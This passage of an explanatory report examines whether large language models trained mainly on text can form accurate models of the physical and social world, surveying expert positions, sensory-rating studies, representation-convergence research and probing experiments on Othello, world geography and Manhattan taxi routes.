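# Whether large language models alone can understand the physical and social world accurately

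## The question, the terms and the main positions

A large language model is a neural network, a program with billions of adjustable numbers. It learns to predict the next piece of text in very large amounts of writing, then goes through further training to answer questions and carry out tasks. Such models power ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. They can do a wider range of tasks than any other kind of AI, and the same model can draft a contract, explain a tax rule, write software and prove a theorem. Some researchers expect that more training of this kind will also give the models an accurate understanding of the world. Others think that learning mainly from text leaves gaps that more text cannot fill, and that other methods will be needed. The dispute covers both the physical world, such as whether a stack of boxes will fall, and the social world, such as how a group of voters will answer a question.

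### How a language model works

Large language models are trained on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. "Unbreakable", for example, might become "un", "break" and "able". Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner for his work on neural networks and a leading critic of language models, estimates that a typical model is trained on about 20 trillion tokens, and that nearly all the text publicly available on the internet comes to 20 or 30 trillion. He gave these figures in an interview that the Chinese technology site IT之家 reported in *杨立昆：仅靠文本训练AI永远无法达到人类水平智能* (2026).

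In the first stage, pre-training, the network reads a stretch of text and gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. The probability it gives to a whole text is the product of these steps:

P(w₁, w₂, …, wₙ) = P(w₁) × P(w₂ | w₁) × … × P(wₙ | w₁, …, wₙ₋₁)

Training lowers the average penalty, −log₂ P(the token that came next). Suppose the text runs "The glass fell off the table and", and the next word is "broke". A model that gave "broke" a probability of one half gets a penalty of 1 bit, and a model that gave it one in a hundred gets about 6.6 bits. An algorithm then slightly changes the model's adjustable numbers in the direction that would have reduced the penalty, and repeats the process on more text. Nothing in this stage checks the sentence against an actual glass, because the model's predictions are scored only against what people wrote.

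A pre-trained model continues text, so it may well respond to a question with four more questions, because lists of questions are common on the internet. To make it more useful, developers train it further. People compare pairs of answers, and their choices train a separate network, the reward function, to score answers automatically. The language model is then trained to produce answers that score highly. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI and its chief scientist at the time, explained to the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in March 2023 that people are needed only to train the reward function, and the rest of the training is automatic.

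Developers also set the model tasks with checkable answers, such as a mathematics problem with a known solution or a program that has to pass tests. The model may take thousands of steps, or hundreds of thousands, before it submits a solution. A grader scores the solution, and the score serves as a training signal for every step that led to it. Sutskever described the method this way in November 2025, in a second interview, Patel's *Ilya Sutskever*. He had gathered from posts on Twitter that companies were by then spending more computing power on this kind of training than on pre-training. In this stage, unlike the others, something besides human writing and human taste can correct the model, such as whether a program runs.

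For a model to process an image, software first cuts it into small patches and turns each patch into a list of numbers in the same form the network uses for tokens. The model then processes the image like any other sequence. To use a tool, the model writes a text request, such as a web search or a calculation, in an agreed format. Ordinary software carries out the request and adds the result to the model's input, and the model continues from there.

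### Three senses of "alone"

Whether language models *alone* can understand the world accurately depends on what "alone" excludes. In the strictest sense, it covers text-only models, which have learned from nothing but text. A looser sense includes multimodal models, which have also learned from images, sound or video. An even looser sense includes models with tools, which can search, run code or call a simulator while they work.

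"Large language model" can mean a text-only model, a multimodal model or a model with tools, and each would estimate the length of the walk from a hotel to the station differently. A text-only model has to rely on what people have written about the two places. A multimodal model can read a photograph of the street map. A model with tools can query a route planner, in which case most of the accuracy comes from the route planner. The answer to the question may therefore be yes for one sense of the term and no for another, and much of the public argument consists of people using different senses. The leading models of 2026 are multimodal and usually work with tools, so their successes are not evidence that text alone is enough, and they may succeed where a text-only model fails.

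### What counts as an accurate picture

In this dispute, "understanding" means measurable performance. *The Debate Over Understanding in AI's Large Language Models* (2023), by Melanie Mitchell and David Krakauer, surveys the separate philosophical debate over whether the word can properly apply to a language model at all. Mitchell's *LLMs and World Models, Part 1* describes a 2022 survey in which language-processing researchers split almost evenly on whether a text-only model could ever understand language in some non-trivial sense.

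Performance is easier to define. This report uses the term fidelity for how closely a model's answers and predictions match the world. Four tests measure fidelity, and all four can be illustrated with a bathtub that holds 150 litres and a tap that delivers 10 litres a minute.

- **Correct detail.** How long does the bath take to fill? Fifteen minutes.
- **Consistency across related questions.** How much water is in it after five minutes? Fifty litres. A model that answers "it is half full" has contradicted its own fifteen minutes, and so has no single picture of the bath, however sensible each answer looks by itself.
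- **Calibration**, the match between confidence and accuracy. Of all the answers that a model gives with 90 percent confidence, about nine in ten should be right. The amount of water follows from the figures. Whether the bather will find it too hot does not, and the model's confidence should drop accordingly.
- **Correct prediction after a change.** After five minutes somebody pulls the plug, and the drain takes 12 litres a minute while the tap runs on. The bath now loses two litres a minute and is empty 25 minutes later.

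A model can describe a bath in detail from memory if enough people have written about baths, but memory is little help in predicting what happens once the plug is pulled. Jacob Andreas of MIT has ranked kinds of model by the questions they can answer, and Mitchell explains his ranking with the solar system. A look-up table holds fixed answers to fixed questions. A map shows which planet is nearest the Sun. An orrery, a mechanical model with moving planets, also shows the planets' later positions relative to one another. Only a simulator, which includes the forces, can show how the Earth's orbit would change if the Sun were five percent heavier. Mitchell found evidence of something like maps in language models, and perhaps of orreries, but not much evidence of detailed simulators.

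Researchers are looking for what they call a world model, a model of a situation and how it will change that a system can use to predict and plan. The idea goes back at least to 1943, when the psychologist Kenneth Craik proposed that an organism carries a small-scale model of reality in its head and tries out actions on it before taking them. The term has no agreed definition. According to 蒋 (2026) in *追逐通用人工智能，世界模型多头并进*, Mitchell has complained that it now stands for everything that current AI lacks.

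The rival explanation of what language models learn is a "bag of heuristics", a large collection of separate rules of thumb that each work in some situations and may contradict one another. Quanta Magazine's *'World Models,' an Old Idea in AI, Mount a Comeback* favored this explanation in September 2025. A large enough collection can do very well on detail, but it would probably be inconsistent and fail badly when conditions change. A high score on ordinary questions therefore does little to show which explanation is right.

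### Why language models have the widest reach

The case for building on language models starts from the fact that people have written about nearly everything, including plumbing, grief, case law and the orbits of moons. A single training objective, predicting this text, covers every subject, so nobody has to design a separate learning problem for each. Sutskever says a main strength of pre-training is that developers don't have to think hard about which data to include, because they use all of it (Patel).

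Training data is scarcer for robots than for language models. OpenAI gave up robotics because there was too little of it, Sutskever told Patel in 2023. He said a hundred robots would be "a giant operation" and still not yield much data. Even people who want to replace language models concede that these models have an advantage in their training objective. Fei-Fei Li, who built the image collection ImageNet and now runs World Labs, a company that develops world models, wrote in *From Words to Worlds* in November 2025 that her field was still looking for a training task as simple as next-token prediction. Video is plentiful, but nobody has yet found a training task that works as well for it as next-token prediction does for text.

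The other part of the case is that skills carry over from one subject to the next, and results from late 2026 are notable evidence for this. In October OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions or progress on 372 mathematics problems. It withdrew three of them the next day over a sign error, as Retraction Watch reported in *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (October 2026). The model had worked through about 4,000 problems, mostly from a single prompt each, according to Zvi Mowshowitz in *New Math from OpenAI* (October 2026). In papers dated December 4, an internal OpenAI model disproved the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture, a major open problem in topology. The main result has a proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, as GeekRadar reported in *OpenAI's four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges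 on one sphere* (December 2026).

ARC-AGI-3 tests whether a system can apply what it has learned to new situations better than mathematics does, because people write about mathematics, while ARC-AGI-3 puts the system in small, unfamiliar game-like environments and leaves it to work out the rules. When the ARC Prize Foundation launched the test in March 2026, with a paper of the same name, humans could solve every environment and the leading models scored under 1 percent. In November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3 percent on the standard setup and 100 percent on a setup adapted to OpenAI's models, according to ARC Prize figures quoted in Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (November 2026). The difference of about 30 points depended on the setup around the model, which shows how hard it can be to define "alone".

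In November 2025 Sutskever told Patel that models "generalize dramatically worse than people". He compared them to a student who has practised competitive programming for 10,000 hours, and said that a student who did well after only a hundred hours would have the better career. He also suspected that developers unintentionally choose practice tasks that resemble the public tests. The leap in ARC-AGI-3 scores came later and is evidence against his pessimism, though it does not rule out his suspicion about practice tasks. Mathematics and puzzle games are also closed worlds with exact rules, so skill at them may not carry over to kitchens or electorates.

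### Prediction as a route to a world model

Sutskever gave the optimists their best-known argument in March 2023, on stage with Jensen Huang of Nvidia, the day after GPT-4 was released. "This text is actually a projection of the world," he said, according to the transcript in Miessler's *Ilya Explains How LLMs Create a World Model* (2026). He argued that a network that compresses text well enough has to learn something about the process that produced it, which is people living in a world. He made a stronger claim to Patel the same month, that predicting the next token well means understanding the reality that led to it.

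A till receipt shows why this argument is serious. Suppose a receipt lists eleven items and their prices, and the next token is the total. However familiar a model is with the style of receipts, it needs to add up the prices to predict that number reliably. Much of what people write is similar to some degree, because the next word depends on a fact, a motive or a law of nature. The most efficient way to predict that word across millions of texts may be to model what it depends on.

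Sutskever's argument concerns what a model would need in order to predict text "well", but real models predict imperfectly and might get most of their score from shortcuts. Text is also a projection of the world that loses information, just as a cup's shadow does not show whether the cup is full. Sutskever never claimed that training should stay limited to text. In 2023 he thought that one could go very far on text and that adding other kinds of data looked fruitful. By November 2025 he no longer believed that a hundred times more scale would transform everything, and he spoke of a return to "the age of research" (Patel).

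The heads of the big laboratories have made bolder predictions about the models. In January 2026 Dario Amodei of Anthropic told an audience at Davos that AI would reach Nobel-level research in several fields within two years, as Kahn (2026) reported in *AI luminaries at Davos clash over how close human-level intelligence really is*. His forecast is about products that see images and use tools, so it does not defend the view that text alone is enough. According to Quanta Magazine, OpenAI and Google DeepMind are betting that a world model will form by itself once the training data include enough video and 3D simulation, which extends Sutskever's reasoning beyond text.

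### Text as the wrong foundation

LeCun left Meta in November 2025 to found AMI Labs, which builds world models from video. At Davos he said that neither language models nor any other system trained only on text would ever reach human-level intelligence (Kahn). He thinks language models have done so well because language is easy. In Seoul in October 2026 he granted that they excel at programming and mathematics, where sequences are predictable, but argued that most information in the real world is much less predictable, as IT之家 reported in *AI教父”杨立昆：下一代AI须理解现实世界* (2026). In November he added that a four-year-old has taken in as much data through the eyes as the largest models get from text. His favourite evidence is that no household robot can do a new task without training and no car can drive itself everywhere in all conditions, though a teenager learns to drive in hours.

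The absence of robots is suggestive, but Sutskever's explanation, that there is too little robot data, fits it about as well. A small model beating a large one at picturing the world would be more direct evidence. *Yann LeCun tient peut-être la preuve que la taille d'un LLM* (Cadot, 2026) reports that LeCun and Randall Balestriero say they have such evidence from a study of October 29, 2026, in which the losing language model was 660 times bigger.

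Li objects to the design of language models as well as to what they learn from. She calls them "wordsmiths in the dark", and her best reason is that some knowledge never gets written down. Firefighters in a collapsing building, she says, judge what will hold by an instinct for which language is no substitute. In her view, adding images has not solved the problem. In November 2025 she wrote that the best multimodal models rarely beat chance at estimating distance, orientation and size, and could not find their way through mazes (Li). She partly blames the practice of turning video into a one- or two-dimensional sequence of tokens, which she says makes it hard for a model to count the different chairs in a room. If she is right about that, the problem lies in the design, and more images of the same kind will help only slowly. However, her list of failures is a year old, and the field changes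 quickly.

Both have a financial stake in the answer. VentureBeat reports that AMI Labs raised $1.03 billion shortly after World Labs raised $1 billion. People who sell language models have a financial stake too, so having one is no reason to discount either side.

### Breadth from language, precision from elsewhere

A third group would keep the language model but use it for only part of the work. Joshua Tenenbaum, a cognitive scientist at MIT, holds that intelligence means building a mental model of the world and simulating what would happen, to avoid serious mistakes in reality (蒋). He proposes that a language model translate a question into a small simulation program, which then does the reasoning.

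Demis Hassabis co-founded and now chairs Google DeepMind, the laboratory that makes Gemini. He was slow to believe in language models, but now thinks that language contains more information about the world than he had supposed, partly because the people who rate a model's answers have lived in that world. He still thinks something is missing. In January 2026 he told a Davos audience that "maybe we need one or two more breakthroughs" before AI matches the full range of human abilities, and he named learning from few examples, continual learning, long-term memory and planning among the gaps (Kahn). In June he said that AI must understand "the world of atoms, not just the world of bits", as Albergotti (2026) reported in *Demis Hassabis on the link between AI for art and AI for science*. He looks to models of video and simulated environments for that understanding. At Davos he expected human-level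 AI in five to ten years; by October he expected it within two or three, according to 程 (2026), in *被谷歌下架的哈萨比斯，对AGI改口了*.

The bathtub example shows the appeal of combining a language model with a simulation. Ten lines of code can track the water exactly for any length of time, with the plug in or out. But the code covers only baths, so something else has to recognise that the question is about a bath, pick out the figures and account for the drain. Language models are good at this. If the model misreads the question, though, the simulation will return a precise answer to a different one, and the precision will make that answer more convincing.

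These views lead to different predictions about a model's errors. If prediction at scale is enough, larger text-only models should get steadily better at predicting what happens when the plug is pulled in a bath that nobody has written about. LeCun expects them to remain unreliable in such cases at any size, and Li expects much the same of multimodal models that represent the world as a string of tokens. Testing Tenenbaum's view would mean comparing the same model with and without a simulator.

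## What text conveys about colour, smell and touch

A text-only model has no senses, so one would most expect it to make mistakes about how things look, smell and feel. Some researchers have argued that such mistakes are unavoidable, however much text the model is trained on.

### Meaning from words alone

In *The Symbol Grounding Problem*, Harnad (1990) asked readers to imagine learning Chinese from a dictionary that explains Chinese words in Chinese. Someone who already speaks another language might manage it, much as codebreakers have deciphered ancient scripts with the help of what they know about the world. Harnad thought it would be impossible for someone learning Chinese as a first language, because every entry leads only to more characters and the learner never finds out what any of them stands for. Access to all of Chinese literature would not help either.

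Harnad's solution does not require a separate experience for every word. Somebody who has learned by sight to recognise horses and stripes can recognise their first zebra from the description "a horse with stripes". Some words need a direct connection to the senses, and the rest can get their meaning from those words. Harnad limited his claim to theories of the human mind. He saw no reason to demand grounding, the connection between a symbol and the thing it is about, in a machine that does its job without it, though he suspected that robots and machine vision would work better with it.

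*Climbing towards NLU* (Bender and Koller, 2020) turned this into an argument about language models. Two English speakers, stranded on separate islands, send each other messages through an undersea cable. A very intelligent octopus taps the cable. It knows no English, but it is good at statistics and learns to predict how one of them will reply to the other. Then it cuts the cable and replies in that person's place. It manages small talk, and when the other islander describes a new coconut catapult, it can reply "Cool idea, great job!" But when a bear attacks and the islander, who has only some sticks, asks how to make a weapon, the octopus can't help because it has no idea what a stick or a bear is.

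The argument has three premises:

1. Meaning is a relation between language and something outside it, which Bender and Koller take to be what the speaker intends to convey.
2. A language model learns only from language.
3. Language alone does not contain enough information to work out that relation.

If all three premises hold, a language model cannot learn meaning, however much text it is trained on. The definition of meaning matters little for fidelity, which is how well answers match the world. The premise about training was true of GPT-2, the OpenAI model that Bender and Koller discussed, but is false of multimodal models. Later results cast the most doubt on the claim that language contains too little information.

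Bender and Koller tried the bear question on GPT-2, which replied "You're not going to get away with this!" Today's chatbots give sensible advice about bears, partly because people have written a lot about them, whereas the octopus could learn only from two people's messages. Bender and Koller expected that a system without meaning would have to memorise endless pairs of messages and replies, because people keep finding new things to talk about. Memorisation poorly explains how models prove new theorems. Still, proving theorems and giving advice about bears don't show whether a model has an accurate picture of what things look and feel like.

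### How models and people rate words

In *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features*, Xu, Peng and colleagues (2025) tested this with about 4,400 English words, such as "flower" and "justice". They used human ratings from two existing collections. In the Glasgow Norms, 829 people rated words for general features. Xu and colleagues used seven of these: how pleasant a thing is, how exciting, how large, how concrete, how easy to imagine, how masculine or feminine, and how much control it makes a person feel. In the Lancaster Norms, 3,500 people rated how strongly they experience each thing through sight, hearing, touch, taste, smell and sensations inside the body, and through actions of the legs, arms, mouth, torso and head.

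Four models rated the words, following nearly the same instructions as the people. GPT-3.5 from OpenAI and PaLM from Google were trained only on text, while OpenAI's GPT-4 and Google's Gemini were also trained on images. The OpenAI models returned objections that they had no body and could not experience anything, so the researchers asked how much *human beings* experience each thing.

For each feature, the researchers checked whether a model agreed with individual people about as closely as those people agreed with one another. The table shows how many features met this standard.

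| Features | GPT-3.5 (text) | PaLM (text) | GPT-4 (text and images) | Gemini (text and images) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General (7) | 4 | 2 | 7 | 3 |
| Senses (6) | 0 | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| Movement (5) | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 |

Together, the four models passed 16 of 28 comparisons for general features, 4 of 24 for the senses and 2 of 20 for movement. GPT-4 performed best. For sight, touch and arm movements, its ratings were closer to an individual person's than two people's ratings were to each other. Its correlation with the average human rating, where 1 would be perfect agreement, was 0.93 for pleasantness, 0.76 for touch and 0.66 for hand and arm movements.

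Comparing words on one feature at a time can be misleading. Pasta and roses both have a strong smell, but pasta is much more like noodles once taste and appearance are included. Xu and colleagues therefore also compared how models and people arrange words by similarity when all the features of one type are combined. In the OpenAI models, agreement with people was only about 0.02 lower for the senses than for general features, but 0.21 lower for movement. In the Google models, it was more than 0.2 lower for both, so movement is the more consistent weakness. The researchers suggest that people describe their movements less often, or that concepts of movement depend more on having a body.

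The researchers also tested whether images explained GPT-4's lead over GPT-3.5. If they did, the gains should be largest for features closely tied to sight, such as how easy a thing is to imagine, and smallest for features such as taste. The results roughly fit this pattern. A feature's tie to sight accounted for 70 percent of the variation in the gains between the OpenAI models, and 26 percent between the Google models.

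This is suggestive, but GPT-4 differed from GPT-3.5 in more than its training on images, and OpenAI has not published enough about either model to separate the causes. Xu and colleagues also report that DeepSeek-V3, a later text-only model, performed about as well as GPT-4. Better training on text may therefore account for much of what looked like the effect of images. *Exploring Multimodal Perception in Large Language Models Through Perceptual Strength Ratings* (2025) is consistent with this. Larger GPT models came closer to people's sensory ratings, but GPT-4 did better than GPT-4o, which OpenAI built to handle images and sound as well as text. All the models' ratings differed from people's more than people's differed from each other's. These models are old as of late 2026, and the size of the gap has probably changed since.

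### What people born blind know about colour

People born blind can show how much language supplies when one sense is missing. Many of them know that red is closer to orange than to green, and that colours form a circle. The *Consensus Paper* on abstract concepts says they can also reason about what causes a thing's colour, and notes that they can learn such things only through communication.

Blind people's knowledge of visual words goes beyond colour names. *Early Production of Imperceptible Words by Infants and Toddlers* recounts that blind and sighted adults give nearly identical judgments of how similar words such as "sparkle" and "glimpse" are. Blind people also show three different brain responses to "rainbow", which they cannot perceive, "freedom", which nobody can perceive, and "rain", which they can feel and hear. They therefore do not seem to treat visual words as just another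 kind of abstract word.

*Adjectives improve color perception in visually impaired people through multisensory stimulation* reports that visually impaired people agree with sighted people more closely about the colours of bananas and stop signs than about the colours of objects whose colour serves no purpose. A likely reason is that people have more cause to mention that a stop sign is red than to mention the colour of a particular mug.

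So people can know a great deal about colour without sight. But blind people, unlike a text-only model, have touch, hearing and a body, and they grew up among people who talked to them about things they were both handling. In Harnad's terms, they already know horses and stripes when they learn about the zebra. *Memory and Representation of Vision-Related Verbs in Early Blind Individuals* distinguishes the claim that sensory experience is necessary for understanding a word from the claim that it merely helps. The evidence from blindness counts against the claim that any single sense is necessary, but it does not show that language is enough when every sense is missing.

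### Colour wheels and pitch spirals from text

Language models come closer to that extreme case, and they do better than one would expect from the octopus argument. In *Large language models predict human sensory judgments across six modalities*, Marjieh, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2023) asked GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to rate how similar two colours, sounds or tastes are, on a scale from 0 to 1. The models received only written descriptions, such as the code #FF0000 for pure red, and three sample ratings from people.

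The ratings of the best model, GPT-4, correlated with people's at 0.92 for pitch, 0.89 for both colour and loudness, 0.57 for consonants, 0.54 for taste and 0.42 for the timbre of musical instruments. When the researchers split the human raters into two groups, the groups' ratings correlated at 0.90 for pitch and 0.46 for consonants, so on both GPT-4 agreed with people about as well as people agreed with each other. The pitch and consonant ratings were new, so the models could not have memorised them.

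The researchers then used the ratings to draw maps that place similar items close together. The colours formed the colour wheel, and the musical tones formed a spiral. Western listeners hear two notes an octave (twelve semitones) apart as alike, and the models' similarity ratings rose sharply at that distance.

The format probably helped, because a colour code gives the amounts of red, green and blue, so subtracting one code from another would give a rough idea of how close two colours are. Taste and timbre have no such code, and the models scored lowest on them. Subtraction would not produce the octave effect, which the models most likely learned from writing about music.

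GPT-4 also had trouble with the boundaries between colours, though it got their general layout right. Marjieh and colleagues asked people and models to choose a name for each of 330 standard colours. In Russian, which has separate basic words for light and dark blue, GPT-4 used both, as Russian speakers do. In English, "turquoise" was GPT-4's most common choice for 46 of the colours, but it was people's most common choice for only 15.

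GPT-4's lead over the older models was no larger for colour than for pitch or taste. If learning from images had caused that lead, it should have been largest for colour. This result fits poorly with the link to sight that Xu and colleagues found, but the two tasks differ. Comparing colour codes requires less knowledge of what seeing is like than rating how strongly people experience a flower by sight.

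### Whether text and image models converge

In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) proposed a general explanation for such results. Text and images both come from the same world, so as models improve, a text model's internal representations should become more like an image model's. The name refers to Plato's cave, whose prisoners see only shadows of real things.

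Researchers compared how vision models and language models judge similarity, using about a thousand Wikipedia pictures and their captions. For each picture, they found the ten others that a vision model treated as most similar. They then found the ten captions that a language model treated as most similar to that picture's caption, and counted how many belonged to the same ten pictures. If three matched, the score was 0.3. Language models that were better at predicting text tended to have higher average scores, but the highest was only 0.16. Chance would give about 0.01, and full agreement would give 1.

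Huh and colleagues also offered a mathematical reason. Some learning methods, they showed, end up measuring the similarity of two things, *a* and *b*, by how much more often they occur together than chance would predict:

similarity(a, b) = log [ P(a, b) / (P(a) × P(b)) ]

Suppose red and orange each appear in 10 percent of scenes, and both appear in 4 percent. By chance, they would appear together in only 1 percent, so they occur together four times as often as expected. If every scene were recorded exactly once in text and once in images, these frequencies would be the same in both, and so would the similarities between colours calculated from them. This idea worked quite well for colour, where Huh and colleagues recovered roughly the same layout from text as from the colours that occur together in photographs. Both layouts resembled human perception.

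The condition of exactly one trace each is strong. A caption leaves out most of a picture, and Huh and colleagues asked whether language can convey what it is like to watch a total solar eclipse. Bender and Koller considered it absurd to ask a model that had read English and seen photographs, with nothing to link the two, to count the jumping dogs in a picture. If the hypothesis were fully true, it would undermine this example, because the model's representations of text and images would have the same structure and it might be possible to align them. Even a rough match would make grounding easier to add, and Huh and colleagues cite experiments in which a single linear transformation was enough to connect a vision model to a language model.

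Later tests support only part of the hypothesis. *Seeing Through Words, Speaking Through Pixels* (2025) found that text and image models share distinctions of meaning that also match human judgments. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, corrected the similarity scores for model size. Most of the similarity in overall layout then disappeared, but agreement about which items are close neighbours remained.

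In *Back into Plato's Cave*, Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) suspected that even this agreement between text and image models was coarse. Among a thousand pictures, the nearest match for a car may be the only other car, so both models pick it. Among millions, a vision model can find a car in the same pose, while a language model finds a caption about the same make. When they enlarged the collection from 1,024 pictures to 15 million, the agreement score fell from 0.135 to 0.008, while pairs of models that had both learned from images, or both from text, still scored between 0.35 and 0.62. Text and image models agreed on broad categories but arranged the details within them differently. Longer captions raised agreement, but only up to 100 to 250 words.

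The newest test gives the hypothesis more support. Koepke and colleagues had found that recent language models no longer came closer to vision models as they improved. In *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?*, Herbst, Roschmann and colleagues (2026) found that they still do if the captions are careful and informative. The text–image score rose to just above 0.3, compared with about 0.5 for two models of the same kind. But they used 1,024 pictures at a time, so their result does not address the objection about fine detail.

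*The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) also raises the philosophical objection that similar internal structure is not enough to show that two models represent the same reality, since a family tree and a company's organisation chart can have the same shape. The objection is fair, but the match with human judgments of colour and pitch is unlikely to be pure coincidence. On this evidence, Bender and Koller underestimated how much of the world's general layout text contains, though they may still be right about the details.

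### What people leave out when they write

In *Why We Need World Models for AGI*, Alaswad, Alrahhal and colleagues (2026) name three kinds of information that text under-reports: exact quantities, events that happen at the same time, and what a person perceives from the inside. They think text is much better at conveying causes, the order of events, intentions and social norms. They argue for this list but do not test it. Their experiment used a number game, in which three older language models usually lost to a small program that had practised on a simulation of the game.

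Given the height of the table, a language model can calculate how the cup falls in the sentence "She knocked the cup off the table but caught it", because the law of falling bodies is in many textbooks. If the table is 75 centimetres high, the cup reaches the floor in √(2 × 0.75 / 9.8), or about 0.39 seconds. A person needs roughly 0.2 seconds to react, and by then the cup has fallen 20 centimetres and is moving at two metres a second. She has less than 0.2 seconds left to reach for where the cup will be. But the sentence does not give the height of the table, the spin of the cup or how much tea was in it.

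When a woman catches a falling cup, her eyes follow it while her knees bend, her arm drops and her fingers open. A written account has to describe these movements one after another, and hardly anyone would record how far her arm had moved when her fingers began to open. Once she touches the cup, the pressure on her skin shows whether it is slipping, and her grip tightens before she has time to think. Asked how she did it, she would probably say that she just grabbed it. A sentence about the catch can still convey clearly that cups break, that she wanted to save this one and that she was probably relieved.

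Text could in principle convey much of this, but people rarely write it down. Somebody could record the cup's height every millisecond, along with the pressure on each fingertip, and print the numbers as text, but another million ordinary sentences about falling cups would mostly leave these details out. Koepke and colleagues note that a picture could likewise be written out pixel by pixel without losing information, though this would throw away the structure that makes images useful to learn from. Xu and colleagues allow that a model might eventually work out a good deal from language alone, but consider this a very inefficient way to learn. Models are already trained on far more text than any person encounters in a lifetime.

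Text limits what a model can recover about a particular event more strictly. The same sentence can describe the fall of a plastic cup or a full porcelain mug, and even a highly capable model cannot tell which one fell if the text leaves that out. Alaswad and colleagues call this ambiguity structural, and suspect that more data alone would not remove it. It does not prevent a model from learning how cups fall in general, but it matters to anyone who has to catch a particular one. Tests of fidelity cannot settle whether any record could convey how the catch felt, because that is a question about consciousness. A robot hand needs only the measurements. Video can supply the motion, but touch sensors have to supply the pressure on the fingers.

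## Whether models trained on routes and orbits learn the map and the law

Tests of sensory concepts have to compare models with people, because there is no exact answer to how strongly a rose smells. Streets and planets allow a stricter test, because city records list every junction in Manhattan and planets follow a known law. Researchers can train a network only on routes or planets' positions and then check whether it has learned the map or the law.

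### Probes, interventions and a board game

As a network processes a token, it produces long lists of numbers, called its internal activity. To find out whether these numbers contain information about some quantity, such as a taxi's location, researchers train a probe, a small separate program that estimates the quantity from them. A successful probe shows that the information is there, but not that the network uses it. To test whether it does, researchers add an intervention, in which they change the numbers so that the probe gives a different estimate and check whether the network's output changes to match.

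Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, did both with the board game Othello. Two players take turns placing black and white discs on a 64-square board. Each move must trap at least one of the opponent's discs between two of the player's own, and the trapped discs change colour. The researchers trained a small network, Othello-GPT, on 20 million games of random legal moves, with one token for each square. The training data included neither the rules nor any depiction of the board, yet the network's top prediction was an illegal move only 0.01 percent of the time. Memorisation can't explain this, because the error rate rose only to 0.02 percent when the researchers left out of the training data every game that began with one of the four possible opening moves.

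Their best probe misclassified 1.7 percent of the squares, compared with about 26 percent for the same kind of probe on an untrained network. For the intervention, they changed one disc on the internal board, for example from white to black, and compared the predicted moves with the legal moves on the altered board. The predictions averaged 0.12 errors per position, compared with 2.68 when they left the internal board unchanged. The intervention worked even for boards that no legal game can produce, so the network was very probably computing its moves from the internal board.

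This probe was itself a small network. Simpler probes, which only add up weighted numbers, got more than 20 percent of the squares wrong. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, found that simple probes do work if they describe each disc by whether it belongs to the player whose turn it is, rather than by whether it is black or white. A probe may therefore fail just because researchers looked for the wrong description. Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, repeated the test with seven language models, including LLaMA-2 and Qwen2.5, and found the board layout in all of them.

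### A world map in a text-only model

*Language Models Represent Space and Time* (Gurnee and Tegmark, 2023) looked for a map of the world in Llama 2, a family of text-only models from Meta. The researchers ran the names of nearly 40,000 places through the models and trained simple probes to read each place's latitude and longitude from the models' internal activations. In the largest model, the probe accounted for 91 percent of the variation in location among places it had not been trained on. The figure was 86 percent for places within the United States, but only 36 percent within New York City, where the places included schools, churches and bridges. Probes could also read dates, accounting for 84 percent of the variation in the years historical figures died. Larger models generally did better.

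Gurnee and Tegmark acknowledged that their result could arise even if the model stored only which country each place is in, because the probe could learn during its training where each country lies. They tested this by leaving out one country at a time when training the probe. On a scale where 0 is perfect and 0.5 is chance, the average error for places in the missing country rose from 0.07 to 0.16, still well below chance, so the model did contain some real geography. When they did the same with New York's boroughs, the error rose from 0.26 to 0.43, which is close to chance.

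As with colour, text gave the models the broad layout but much less of the detail, probably because people write about Paris far more often than about a particular school in Queens. Gurnee and Tegmark expected that large enough models could eventually form detailed maps of individual cities.

### Taxi routes through Manhattan

In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained networks on routes through Manhattan to test whether a network could learn a city's full map. The researchers represented the street map as 4,580 junctions joined by 9,846 stretches of street. Each route was a list of tokens giving the start, the destination and then the direction of every move, such as north or southwest, with no coordinates or street names.

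The researchers trained one network on the shortest routes between pick-up and drop-off points from real taxi rides. They trained another on similar routes after randomly varying the street lengths to imitate traffic, and a third on random walks through the city. All three gave a legal next turn almost 100 percent of the time. For new pairs of start and destination, 97 percent of the first network's routes were the shortest possible.

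A model that nearly always picks legal next turns may still not have learned the map. Vafa and colleagues give the example of a game in which players drop discs into seven columns, each with room for 1,000 discs. A program that picks columns at random, without looking at the board, makes a legal move more than 99 percent of the time, because a column stays legal until it is full.

Their two tests therefore check sequences of several moves. Suppose four junctions, A, B, C and D, lie from west to east along one street, and every ride starts at A. A taxi can go east or west at both B and C, so a model that confused B with C would still give legal next turns.

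- **Same place, same continuations.** "East" leads to B, and so does "east, east, west". What the taxi can do next depends only on where it is. If a model allows "east, east" after one of these histories but not after the other, no single map fits its answers.
- **Different places, different continuations.** "East" leads to B, while "east, east" leads to C. From B the taxi can go east twice more, but from C only once. A model with the right map allows "east, east" after the first history and rules it out after the second.

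The researchers counted a continuation as allowed if the network gave every turn in it a probability above 1 percent. They also forced detours by sometimes replacing the network's turn with another legal turn chosen at random. They closed no streets, and the destination always remained reachable. The table shows the scores on the two tests, where 1 is perfect, and the share of routes that stayed valid.

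| Training routes | Same place | Different places | No detours | 1% of turns forced | 10% forced | 75% forced |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 0.10 | 0.20 | 99% | 69% | 8% | 0% |
| Shortest, with varied street lengths | 0.05 | 0.24 | 96% | 52% | 3% | 0% |
| Random walks | 0.50 | 1.00 | 99% | 99% | 100% | 74% |

The drop at 1 percent suggests that a single forced turn was enough to ruin most routes that contained one. The shortest training routes averaged just under 40 turns. At that length, only about a third of the test routes would have contained any forced turns, and about a third failed.

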